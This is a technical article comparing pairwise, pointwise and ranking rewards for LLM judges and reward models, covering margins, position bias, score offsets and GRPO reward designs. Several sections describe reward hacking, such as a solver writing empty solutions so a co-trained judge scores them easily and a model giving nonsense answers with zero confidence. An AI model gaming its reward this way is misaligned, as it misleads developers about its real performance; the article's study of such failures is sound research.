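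Their theoretical argument that pairwise training gives fewer false positives at any given true positive rate is circular, because they assume that pairwise training raises every correct step's score and lowers every wrong step's score by the same amount relative to cross-entropy. The supporting plot shows only the scores of wrong steps, and in the table above, pairwise training also rejected more correct steps.

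Being stricter can still be useful. Precision and the two error rates imply that about 86% of PRMBench's steps are correct, so PRISM's accuracy is about 82%, which is lower than that of always saying "correct". But its balanced accuracy is 70%, up from 63%. When a judge picks one of many sampled answers, wrong answers that it accepts do lasting damage. With a yes/no judge and a very large number of samples, the chance of picking a correct answer approaches

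p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

where p is the share of correct samples, α the false positive rate and β the false negative rate. If half the samples are correct and the step-level rates applied to whole answers, this limit would be 58% for the original model and 65% for PRISM. Agrawal and colleagues write that false negatives only slow the approach to the limit, but that is true only when there are no false positives. If PRISM had kept the original model's false negative rate, the limit would be 67%.

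Results beyond PRMBench vary. F1 rose by 0.6 points on the easiest of ProcessBench's four parts and fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points on the other three. The researchers also used each judge as the reward when training a generator with 1.5 billion parameters. The generator scored 42.5% on GSM8K with PRISM and 31.2% with the original judge. On MATH-500, it scored 15.8% with PRISM and 14.2% with the original judge, but on two harder tests it scored slightly lower with PRISM.

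### How large should the required margin be?

A required margin γ can also be added to the Bradley–Terry loss, giving log(1 + e^(γ − m)), where m is the correct answer's lead in score. With γ = 2, the size of the gradient with respect to m rises from 0.5 to 0.88 for a tied pair, and from 0.12 to 0.5 for a pair in which the correct answer leads by 2. Training therefore continues to widen the gap in pairs that are already in the right order.

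In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) tested several margins in a ranking loss for solution steps. The loss ranks correct steps above wrong ones by the margin, and later correct steps above earlier ones. It also fixes a reference score of zero. The table shows, for three generators, how often the judge's choice among 128 solutions to a MATH500 problem was correct.

| Required margin | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
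|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 28.0% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 37.4% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 44.6% | 37.4% | 48.2% |
| 8 | 44.6% | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 42.0% | 37.0% | 39.8% |

With no required margin, ranking did worse than cross-entropy for two of the three generators. The cross-entropy judge trained on about 13% more data, but that probably doesn't explain a nine-point gap. Li and Li argue that too small a margin understates the difference between correct and wrong steps, while too large a margin obscures the order among the correct steps. The problem with large margins applies only to losses that rank correct steps against each other. For a simpler pairwise loss, *Cross-Environment Neural Reranking for Sample-Efficient Action Selection in Text-Based Agents* (2026) found no benefit from a margin above zero in preliminary tests.

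A margin also has little effect unless something limits the size of the scores, because a judge can meet any margin on pairs it already orders correctly by multiplying all its scores by a large enough number. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* by keeping scores between 0 and 1 and penalising large weights.

They start with a language model that chooses the better of two responses, and train a small network to estimate how likely that choice is to match a human's. Each training pair consists of a choice that matched and one that didn't. Their theory bounds the share of new pairs that the network will rank wrongly by the sum of two terms:

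- the share of training pairs that fall short of the margin γ, which grows with γ;
- a complexity term, which grows with the network's weights and shrinks in proportion to 1/γ.

The paper's introduction states the second effect backwards, but the formula is clear. Training alternates between updating the network with γ fixed and choosing the γ that minimises the ranking loss plus a multiple of the weights' overall size divided by γ. The bound is probably too loose to guarantee anything with a few thousand pairs, so it is more a guide to the trade-off.

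Across three judge models and four datasets, the adaptive version raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 over the same network trained with a plain ranking loss, with gains from 0.01 to 0.07. Jin and colleagues also used the estimates to keep only the choices likely to match a human's, with a target of 85% agreement. The share of runs that met the target rose from 37.9% to 51.6% with one set of judges on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless responses, and from 93.4% to 94.8% on AlpacaEval. They didn't test a fixed positive margin or the weight penalty alone, so the benefit of adapting the margin remains unclear.

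Their other measure, the ranking loss, is less suitable for detecting collapse. They count a pair as an error only if the wrong item scores strictly higher, so a constant score would have a ranking loss of zero even though its AUROC would be one half.

### Spurious gaps between good answers

Training on pairs of one good and one bad answer does not teach a judge how to compare two good answers. The judge can meet every required margin and still score some good answers far higher than others, perhaps because of a superficial feature. A generator trained on those scores will then learn to produce that feature.

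Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, address this in reward models for generated video. Their annotators marked single videos as pass or fail, for example on whether bodies looked deformed. Five annotators agreed 77% of the time on this task, compared with 55% when choosing the better of two videos. The researchers then built 350,000 pairs of a pass and a fail, often from different prompts, and added 150,000 "win–tie" pairs of two passes. The loss for a win–tie pair is

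−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. Training on these pairs alone would produce a constant score, but the other 70% of pairs still push passes and fails apart.

To see why this might matter, suppose GRPO compares eight videos. Four are bad and score 0, three are good and score 3, and one good video has a lucky feature and scores 6. The lucky video gets an advantage of 1.98, while the other good videos each get 0.54. If all four good videos scored 3, each would get an advantage of 1.

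Win–tie pairs raised the judge's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%. They had a larger effect on the video generator trained with the judge. Its score for human fidelity, which covers anatomy, clothing and identity, was 0.843 before training, 0.869 after training without win–tie pairs in the judge's data, and 0.900 with them. With a different output layer on the judge, win–tie pairs raised the same score from 0.867 to 0.886.

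When Lian and colleagues added 150,000 pairs that treated two fails as a tie, the fidelity score dropped back to 0.870. Two videos can both fail while one is much worse than the other. The researchers recommend win–tie pairs only where two passes are about equally good. Maths answers that are either right or wrong seem to meet that condition easily, unless the judge must also reward clear explanations.

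Lian and colleagues also compared their loss with cross-entropy on the pass/fail labels. Cross-entropy alone gave an accuracy of 76.0% and an average margin of 1.75, compared with 78.5% and 3.72 for the pairwise loss with win–tie pairs. Adding cross-entropy to the pairwise loss left accuracy almost unchanged at 78.3% but reduced the fidelity score to 0.883, which they attribute to the smaller margin. This explanation is hard to judge from the average margin alone, because doubling every score would double the margin without improving the ranking, and GRPO would cancel the change when it divides by the standard deviation.

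Pairwise training didn't always keep the scores spread out. On the task of matching a video to its prompt, judges with two common kinds of output layer gave many videos the same few scores. They ranked only about 32% of pairs correctly on videos from other generators, mainly because so many pairs were tied. The proposed output layer, which combines information from several layers of the model, avoided this clustering and ranked 60% correctly.

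## What happens when pairwise or ranking rewards are used in reinforcement learning?

The Bradley–Terry and hinge losses adjust a judge's numerical scores directly. A language model that writes its judgment has to learn from a reward for what it wrote, so how the developer computes that reward determines whether a constant output earns a high reward.

### Always answering "A"

The simplest pairwise judge reads two answers, labelled A and B, and earns 1 if it names the better one. Suppose A is better in a share ρ of the pairs. A blind judge that says "A" with probability q then gets an average push on its logit of

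(2ρ − 1) q(1 − q)

This is the formula for the pointwise judge with ρ in place of the base rate. Randomizing the order of each pair makes ρ one half, so always saying "A" earns an average reward of one half, and the reward does not push the judge towards that answer.

A blind judge can still settle on a constant output under pairwise rewards, because nothing pushes it away from one. The constant output takes the form of *position bias*, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a severe case, in which reversing the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of RRM-7B, a judge with 7 billion parameters, from 75.8% to 29.6% on a test of instruction following. Its average over the two orders was 52.7%, barely better than chance.

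Training partly corrects position bias if the judge has some evidence about which response is better, as it also does with balanced pointwise labels. Suppose the judge's logit for "A" is b + d when A is better and b − d when B is better, where b is the bias and d is the strength of the evidence. With b = 2 and d = 1, the judge says "A" 95% of the time when A is better and 73% of the time when B is better. The average gradient on b is −0.076, which reduces the bias. With d = 0.1 the gradient is only about a tenth as large, and with d = 0 it is zero. Position bias should therefore fade where the judge has good evidence and persist where it has little.

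The observations fit this. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge of creative writing at first favoured the second answer, but the share of comparisons in which it chose the first rose towards 50% during reinforcement learning. That share still varied a good deal from batch to batch until the researchers added a separate correction. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared 11 judges on four tests and found that the order of the answers affected verdicts more on harder tests.

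Position bias matters when a judge's verdicts train another model. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), a judge compared images in pairs, and the image shown first won 62.5% of 716,800 comparisons. The first image in each group therefore had an average reward of 0.625 and the last 0.376, although the order was unrelated to content. Judging each pair in both orders made the average reward 0.50 at every position. The generator trained with both orders scored 3.84 points higher, though the paper doesn't claim to show that position bias caused the difference.

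### Rewarding both orders

A stricter reward scheme gives a reward of 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always says "A" is right in exactly one order, so it gets nothing. A judge that ignores the content and says "A" with probability q has an expected reward of q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5. The gradient with respect to its logit is (1 − 2q) q(1 − q). This moves the judge away from a constant verdict, but only weakly once it has collapsed. At q = 0.99, the gradient is about −0.01.

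*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this reward by training a judge with 8 billion parameters, using GRPO on 22,000 synthetic pairs, each containing a good answer and a deliberately worse one. The table shows results on a benchmark of answers with known correctness.

| Training | Right in original order | Right in swapped order | Right in both | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
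| None | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, rewarded separately | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, rewarded only if both right | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference by itself. The stricter reward made the judge more consistent, but no more accurate in either order. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it got wrong in both rose from about 24% to 27%. On a second benchmark, JudgeBench, its accuracy still differed by 12 points between the two orders.

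Xu and colleagues changed the advantage instead of the reward. Their method, EIS-GRPO, samples 16 verdicts for each order of a pair and compares each verdict both with the others for the same order and with all 32. A judge that always outputs "A" gets all 16 right in one order and all 16 wrong in the other. Because the verdicts within each order earn the same reward, only the comparison across all 32 provides a training signal.

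They compared it with ordinary GRPO, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter judge:

| Training | Same answer chosen in both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 49.1% |
| GRPO, balanced labels | 73.4% | 52.0% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 77.7% | 51.7% |
| EIS-GRPO | 81.1% | 56.9% |

These results are also from JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs, so the lead over GRPO with balanced labels is just 17 pairs. On a larger benchmark of 1,483 pairs, EIS-GRPO was right in both orders 45.0% of the time, compared with 41.3% for balanced labels. Even the best of these judges gave a different verdict on nearly a fifth of pairs when the order changed, so balanced labels don't remove position bias.

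### Pairwise rewards for separate scores

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge that reads one answer at a time, so it can't have a position bias. It scores each answer from 0 to 10 and gets a reward of 1 if it gives the better answer in a pair the higher score. A judge that gives every answer the same score ties every pair and gets no reward. *MJ1* (2026), a judge of text and images, uses the same rule but writes both scores in one response.

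On the first benchmark, training cut ties, where the 8-billion-parameter model gave both answers the same score, from 25.1% of pairs to 9.4%. The trained model ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, which Whitehouse and colleagues compare favourably with the 43.9% that their best pairwise judge of that size got right in both orders. But that measure is harder on pairwise judges, because one that guessed at random would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, while random scores would rank about half of all pairs correctly. If a tie counts as half right, the trained model's separate scores were 58.5% accurate, almost the same as the pairwise judge's accuracy in a single order.

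Rewarding the size of the score gap can cause a different problem. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of generated images, at first using the Bradley–Terry probability as the reward. Because a wider gap always increases this reward, the scores of preferred images kept rising and the scores of the other images kept falling, even in pairs that were already in the right order. They call this *score polarization*. A judge whose scores pile up at the two ends of the scale can't distinguish a good image from an excellent one, even though its output isn't constant.

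Their alternative, PD-GRPO, gives a fixed reward once the score gap is large enough. The judge generates eight separate evaluations of each image in a pair. An evaluation of the preferred image gets a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the other image's average by more than a margin, and an evaluation of the other image gets a reward of 1 if its score falls below the preferred image's average by more than that margin. GRPO then compares all 16 evaluations, so the group covers both a better and a worse output, unlike a GRPO group for an ordinary pointwise judge. If all 16 scores are equal, though, every reward is zero and the pair provides no learning signal.

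After supervised training, PD-GRPO raised the judge's accuracy from 65.8% to 67.9% on an image-generation test and from 53.0% to 58.2% on an image-editing test. These figures compare it only with supervised training, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward cap.

### V1-Infer

*$V_1$* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) first describes a way to use pairwise judgments without training. A model writes several solutions to a problem, then reads them two at a time and rates each from 1 to 10. Comparing every pair of 16 solutions would take 120 calls to the model, but the paper's method, V1-Infer, uses between 16 and 48. It first compares every solution with at least two others, then pairs solutions with similar win records. A win by a wide margin in the ratings counts for more than a narrow one, and the solution with the best weighted record becomes the final answer.

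Comparing solutions in a tournament, instead of rating each one alone, raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 66.1% to 73.3% on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing solutions rather than from how the pairs are chosen. On another set of 131 problems, accuracy was 72.5% with random pairs and 76.3% with the tournament, a difference of five problems.

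Pointwise ratings, which score each solution in isolation, were often close to constant. On one problem, the model gave 12 of 16 solutions the maximum score, though only four were correct. Singh and colleagues also list rankings for five software bugs, and the pointwise rankings mostly follow the order in which the model wrote the patches, as in 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 4, 2. Tied scores would produce this pattern if the program broke ties by position. In three of the five cases, pointwise scoring selected patch 0, which was wrong each time.

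### V1-PairRL

V1-PairRL trains one model to write solutions and to judge them. Each step works as follows:

1. The model writes four solutions to a programming problem, and tests label each one 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.
2. The training program forms pairs that contain at least one correct solution.
3. The model reads a pair and rates both solutions. The program converts each rating to a score v between 0 and 1.
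4. A score within 0.2 of the solution's label y earns 1 − |v − y|, and any other score earns nothing. The judge's reward is the average for the two solutions.
5. The program updates the model on its solutions and its judgments together, with equal weight.

The reward is therefore pointwise, even though the judge sees pairs: it doesn't depend on the gap between the two scores.

Singh and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 150 steps on 24,000 programming problems. For each problem, the model generated four solutions and four judgments, while a baseline trained only to solve problems generated eight solutions. They also trained a pointwise version, V1-PointRL, which rates one solution at a time under the same reward rule.

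When each model chose among 16 of its own solutions, V1-PairRL solved 53.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench-v5, compared with 47.4% for V1-PointRL. V1-PairRL also led by 6.8 points on a newer version of that benchmark and by 7.3 points on CodeContests.

These gaps don't isolate the effect of pairwise training. V1-PairRL used 32 judgments per problem, while V1-PointRL used 16. Pairwise judging also added 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench-v5 for the same model before reinforcement learning. When the solver-only baseline also used V1-Infer, V1-PairRL led it by 3.6 points on one of the LiveCodeBench sets. On CodeContests, V1-PairRL was already about 6 points ahead of V1-PointRL with a single attempt and no judging, so most of its lead there may come from writing better solutions.

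### The safe-bet collapse

Singh and colleagues use the 0.2 cut-off to prevent a collapse. Without it, they report, the judge learns to give every solution a middling score such as 0.5, because this minimises the risk of being very wrong.

That explanation doesn't follow from the reward. If a solution has probability p of being correct, a score of v earns on average

pv + (1 − p)(1 − v) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)v

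This is a straight line in v, so the best score is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when it is below. With p = 0.7, a score of 1 earns 0.7 and a score of 0.5 earns 0.5. A middling score is among the best only when p is exactly one half, and then every other score does equally well. It does avoid the worst outcomes, but maximising the average reward gives no credit for that. (Under the Brier reward, the best score would be p.)

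So something else probably contributed. If a judge can use the fact that a pair contains one correct solution, but can't identify which one it is, p = ½ for both. If the judge already tends to give middling scores, nothing then pushes it away from them.

Middling scores could also be a step toward better ones. A plausible but flawed solution might have a 20% chance of being correct, yet the judge usually scores it at 0.9. On average, a score of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.26, while 0.5 earns 0.50 and 0.1 earns 0.74. If the judge almost never gives such a solution a low score, training can only reinforce the middling scores at first.

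The damage may have extended beyond the judge. According to the paper's appendix, removing the cut-off made the model's *solutions* collapse in the pointwise version. The paper includes no ablation of the cut-off, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

The cut-off makes middling scores worthless, but it leaves another constant in place. Always giving top marks earns ½ on a pair with one correct solution and the full reward on a pair with two. If the solver is right with probability p each time and every eligible pair is equally likely to be used, this constant earns on average

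1 / (2 − p)

That is 0.53 when the solver is right 10% of the time, 0.67 at 50% and 0.91 at 90%. These numbers are also the share of correct solutions among those the judge sees. Leaving out pairs of wrong solutions removes most of the imbalance on hard problems, where always answering "incorrect" would otherwise be right 90% of the time. It barely changes the imbalance on easy problems, and it creates an imbalance when the solver is right half the time.

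Singh and colleagues' results show that their judge didn't give top marks to every solution, since every comparison would then have been a tie and the tournament would have gained nothing. A developer could remove the incentive to do this by training only on pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution. A judge that gave every solution the same score would then earn a reward of ½, however good the solver became. Rewarding the judge only when the correct solution gets the higher score would lower that to zero.

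### The empty-solution loop

The rule against pairs of wrong solutions is also meant to stop the solver from making the judge's work too easy. Singh and colleagues report that if the judge trains on such pairs, the solver may start to write empty or trivially wrong solutions, which the judge can easily score near 0 to collect the full reward.

This resembles the confidence reward hacking in which a model answered with nonsense and reported zero confidence. In that case, one response contained both the answer and the confidence, so the reward reinforced both. In V1-PairRL, the solver's reward depends only on whether its solution passes the tests, so as the equations stand, an empty solution earns the solver no reward. The judge's reward doesn't reinforce the solution either, because the solution is part of the judge's prompt and the policy gradient doesn't reinforce prompts.

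The two tasks share parameters, so an update that improves the judge could make the solver worse. Recovery would then be difficult, because when all four solutions to a problem fail, the solver learns nothing from them, while the judge still receives full reward and keeps changing the shared parameters. Under the pairing rule, a problem with four failed solutions trains neither the solver nor the judge.

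The solver could break down even when the judge wasn't the cause. When it put its reasoning inside the code, it wrote such long comments that it ran out of space, earned no reward and stopped improving. Singh and colleagues had to tell it not to reason there.

### Rewards from a ranking

Some rewards depend on where an output ranks among many. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions and state its confidence, so that a user can keep the most confident answers and pass the rest to a human. To measure success, they sort the answers by confidence, find the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average these rates. A lower average is better, and only the order of the confidences affects it, not their values.

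This is hard to turn into a reward for one answer, because a stated confidence of 0.8 might rank near the top of one set of answers and near the bottom of another. Ranking the whole dataset after every update would be far too slow. Their method, RLSR (Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward), ranks the answers in the current batch instead: 32 answers to each of 48 questions, or 1,536 in all. An answer that ranks r-th from the bottom among N gets a weight of

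α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

and earns +α if it is right and −α if it is wrong. With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. If one of the four is wrong, the total reward is 3.5 when the wrong answer ranks last and −0.17 when it ranks first. If all four state the same confidence and share the weights equally, the total is 2. GRPO then compares the rewards for each question as usual. Groups in which every answer is right can still be informative, because the more confident answers earn more.

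The table compares three rewards for Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset. The average confidences cover only the questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong.

| Reward | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy of most confident 10% | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 0.98 | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.45 | 0.39 | 53.5% | 0.05 |
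| RLSR | 0.89 | 0.52 | 66.0% | 0.24 |

The first model's confidence is nearly constant, as expected, since its reward ignores confidence. The second model is well calibrated, but its confidence is also nearly constant. RLSR separates right answers from wrong ones much better, but its confidences no longer match the true frequencies.

However, a ranking reward can still favour a constant. If the other answers in the batch are held fixed, an answer with probability p of being right receives an average reward of (2p − 1)α, which is highest at maximum confidence whenever p is above one half. The plain 0/1 reward has the same threshold. If every answer had a better than even chance of being right, each would gain by moving up, and they could all end up tied at the top. The formula for each answer's reward leaves out the loss from pushing other answers down the ranking.

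Luo and colleagues didn't see such a collapse. However, RLSR helped less on maths problems, which the model usually got right. On these problems, the most confident 10% of answers were 78.8% accurate with RLSR and 76.7% with the Brier penalty. The difference in base rates might explain the smaller gain, but so might many other differences between the datasets.

Reducing the batch from 48 questions to 16 barely changed the ranking measure on HotPotQA (0.44 to 0.45) but worsened it on other datasets, from 0.41 to 0.48.

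In a medical test, Luo and colleagues set a confidence cut-off for each model that should have given 75% accuracy. On new questions, RLSR got 78.9% of its answers right and the model with the Brier penalty got 72.2%. But RLSR answered only about 38 of the 1,273 questions (3.0%), and the Brier model only about 18 (1.4%). One more right answer among those 18 would have put the Brier model above 75% too.

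### Rankings within a group

A ranking can also supply the reward when there is no answer key. In *ArenaRL* (2026), a judge's separate scores for several attempts at an open-ended task were so similar that noise hid the real differences. The paper calls this *discriminative collapse*, and replaces the scores with a knockout tournament among the attempts. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same approach and gives the formula. If the best of N attempts has rank 0, an attempt's reward is

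1 − rank/(N − 1)

With eight attempts, the rewards always run from 1 down to 0 in equal steps, so they are never all equal and GRPO always has a gradient. That gradient isn't always useful, because eight equally good attempts get the same spread of rewards as eight very different ones. When the attempts are equally good, noise or position bias determines which ones training reinforces.

Identical rewards can return when the model's task is to produce the ranking. In *RLRank*, Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth trained small language models with GRPO to sort documents by how well they match a search query. A stronger ranking model supplied the reward, so nobody had to label the documents. One version wrote out the whole order and another chose between two documents at a time. Uninformative groups stalled training, a problem Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth call a *zero-gradient deadlock*.

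They resolved it with partial rewards. Partial credit would help with whole rankings because ten documents have about 3.6 million possible orders, so a reward for only the exact order would almost always be zero. Partial credit can give the outputs in a group different rewards. It also limits the reward for a constant output. If the documents arrive in random order, a model that always returns them unchanged puts only half of the pairs in the right order on average.

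After the fix, the 1-billion-parameter version that wrote whole rankings reached an NDCG@10 of 0.854 in 515 training steps, about 3% of a full run. NDCG@10 measures the quality of the top ten results, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The 3-billion-parameter pairwise version chose the better document 76.1% of the time after 396 steps. These two measures aren't comparable. Sorting ten documents takes one call to the model that writes whole rankings, or 45 calls to the pairwise model if every pair is compared.

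## When is a pointwise reward still the better choice?

A pairwise loss is unaffected by the base rate because anything two scores have in common cancels out. But the overall level of the scores also cancels, and a judge needs it to decide whether an answer is good enough. Pointwise rewards are therefore better suited to accepting or rejecting single answers and to comparing answers to different questions. They also take less computation when there are many answers to judge.

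### The missing offset

Suppose a judge trained with the Bradley–Terry loss gives these scores to three answers to each of three questions:

| Question | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 3.1, 2.5 |
| 2 | 5.4, 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | none | 3.4, 2.9, 1.6 |

Every correct answer outscores every wrong answer to the same question, so the ranking is perfect. But if the developer treats the scores as logits and sets the acceptance threshold at zero, the judge accepts all six wrong answers. Subtracting 7 from every score would make the judge reject everything without changing the loss. On question 3, the highest score belongs to a wrong answer, and the pairwise loss doesn't keep that score below any particular level.

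A few labels can supply the missing cut-off. Suppose the developer checks four answers to other questions, and the correct ones score 5.8 and 4.9 while the wrong ones score 3.3 and 2.2. A cut-off of 4.1, midway between 4.9 and 3.3, classifies all nine answers correctly and rejects every answer to question 3. A cut-off fitted to so few examples could easily be wrong for new answers, but the ranking itself doesn't need to change.

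A single cut-off may not be enough if the training pairs only compare answers to the same question, because each question's scores can then have their own offset. Subtracting 3 from the scores on question 1 and adding 3 to those on question 3 changes no margin, so the loss stays the same. But the correct answer to question 1 now scores 3.2, while the wrong answers to question 3 score 6.4, 5.9 and 4.6. The best single cut-off gets six of the nine answers right, which is no better than rejecting everything.

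### Comparing answers to different questions

The offsets of real judges are less arbitrary than this, because one network scores every question. To measure how useful the offsets are, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled the responses to 378 prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and averaged the human ratings of those responses. Six reward models, three trained on pairwise preferences, selected sets with average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would give 2.83, and perfect selection 3.73.

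They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected set fell for all six models. The three trained on pairs lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points, so their per-prompt offsets contained useful information, even though the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine them.

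Better choices about how many responses to keep from each prompt could have added 0.36 to 0.48 points without changing any ranking within a prompt. Perfecting those rankings as well would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 more.

Pointwise training recovers some of this. If e is the judge's score for a response minus its human rating, the squared error over the responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

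average of e² = variance of e + (average of e)²

The first part depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second on the prompt's average level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on both parts and another on the first part alone. The second model ranked slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the set it selected was rated 0.12 points lower on average. A third model, trained with the prompts' average ratings shuffled, did about as badly, so the benefit came from having the right averages. On another dataset, the model trained on both parts beat a Bradley–Terry model by 0.18 points.

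### Giving pairwise scores a zero point

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the offset by letting annotators reject every response on offer. The probability that an annotator chooses response i is then

e^Rᵢ / (1 + Σ e^Rⱼ)

where R is the model's score. The 1 represents the option to reject everything, which always has a score of zero. Adding a constant to every R now changes the probabilities, so the data determine the offset. A response with a score above zero is more likely to be chosen than rejected when it is the only one on offer.

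In an experiment with film-review sentiment, picking the highest-scoring of 32 responses accepted more than twice as many bad responses as sampling only one. A perfect judge would not have this problem, so the increase must come from bad responses that the judge overrates. Stopping only when a response passed a calibrated threshold reduced these failures by 70%. However, a stricter threshold always reduces false acceptances, so the benefit also depends on how many good responses it rejects.

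Class imbalance matters again once the scores have a zero point. Suppose annotators see one response at a time and reject 80% of them. The best constant score is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and a judge that always gives this score rejects everything. Rho and Lee warn against balancing the data, because an even split of acceptances and rejections would raise every score by 1.39. But this shift is a known constant, so a developer can subtract it afterwards.

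The method in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) needs no new labels. It compares each Bradley–Terry score with a reference score, by default the 85th percentile of the scores of the original model's responses. Improvements count fully below the reference but add little reward above it. The reference reflects what the original model can do, not necessarily what is correct. If 95% of the model's answers to a hard question are wrong, even a perfect ranking puts a wrong answer at the 85th percentile.

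### Regression on rewards and on differences

When every answer has a numerical reward, the developer can train on the rewards or on the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* compares the two methods mathematically, using squared error for both and data with many prompts and several responses to each. The pointwise method fits each reward, while the pairwise method fits the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. In this analysis, the true reward is the sum of a part that the judge can learn and a disturbance that depends only on the prompt.

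Prompt difficulty is such a disturbance, because it raises or lowers the rewards of all the responses to a prompt without affecting which one is best. For example, suppose the reward is a quality score between 0 and 1, and a simple judge sees only whether an answer is long or short:

| Question | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | one, scoring 0.9 | three, scoring 0.8 each |
| Hard | three, scoring 0.3 each | one, scoring 0.2 |

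Long answers score 0.1 higher than short ones on both questions. But most of the long answers are to the hard question, so long answers average 0.45 and short ones 0.65. A judge trained on these rewards learns to prefer short answers, and more data of the same kind would not change this. Training the judge on the difference in reward between answers to the same question teaches it, correctly, to prefer long ones.

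The first main result is that differencing removes this kind of error completely. If the judge comes from a finite set of possible scoring functions, the error bound for regression on rewards contains a term for the disturbance that doesn't shrink with more data, but the bound for regression on differences has no such term. The researchers also construct a case in which regression on rewards keeps choosing worse responses however many prompts it is given, while regression on differences almost surely finds the best ones.

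The second result is that neither method is always better for linear judges. Differencing can increase the variance of the estimates, because it discards whatever the responses to a prompt have in common. If nearly every prompt has only long answers or only short ones, few pairs show the effect of length, but comparing absolute rewards across prompts can still reveal it.

A simulation shows both effects. Only one feature of a response affected its value, and only 2% of the responses to a given prompt differed from the others in that feature. *Regret* is the gap in reward between the best response and the one the judge picks. The true values had a typical size of 1. Without a disturbance, regression on rewards had 0.004 lower regret than differencing. Differencing had 0.019 lower regret when the disturbance was half as large as the true values, and 0.249 lower when it was twice as large. Regression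 on rewards had a large advantage (0.84) only when the 2% of exceptions were missing, which left differencing with no relevant comparisons. When there were some exceptions, a weighted mix of the two losses, with the weight chosen by cross-validation, did about as well as the better method.

The researchers also trained linear judges on a language model's internal representations of its responses to 800 prompts, with rewards from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, differencing had clearly lower regret for all three reward models, and with 512 it reduced regret by 10% to 24%. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent advantage. GRPO groups often contain only 8 or 16 outputs, so pointwise regression may do just as well for a developer who reuses them as training data.

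These results apply only indirectly to 0/1 labels and class imbalance. The bounds don't include a base rate, and the researchers leave logistic losses such as Bradley–Terry to future work. Squared error also doesn't favour a constant verdict.

Difficulty also doesn't add a fixed amount to a probability. Suppose one answer's log-odds of being correct are 2 higher than another's. If the weaker answer has a 50% chance of being correct, the stronger one has 88%, a gap of 38 points. On an easier question where the weaker answer has a 95% chance, the stronger one has 99.3%, a gap of only 4 points. Taking differences would therefore remove only part of the effect of difficulty.

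The experiment closest to this setting used success rates from a search over solutions to competition maths problems. With a linear scoring head, judges trained on preferences solved 16 of 100 problems and judges trained on the success rates solved 15. With a small neural network, the counts were 13 and 10. Each method had only one search run, so these differences are too small to show which kind of training is better.

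### Classifiers and Bradley–Terry models as one family

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of their earlier paper on Bradley–Terry models, defines *order consistency* as ranking responses in the same order as the true reward. Bradley–Terry models and classifiers are both meant to achieve this. A Bradley–Terry model fits the difference between two scores, so swapping the responses always reverses its prediction. A classifier is trained with winners as positives and losers as negatives, without using which responses were paired, and its logit serves as the score. If it classifies both responses in a pair correctly, it also ranks them correctly, so its error rates on winners and losers together limit how often it gets the order wrong.

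The experiments covered six language models, two datasets and more than 12,000 training runs. An existing reward model supplied the preferences, with varying amounts of noise, and each trained judge then picked the best of 500 responses. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. But Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. They could therefore be the better choice for maths answers with a reliable checker, and classifiers for human preferences, which tend to be noisier.

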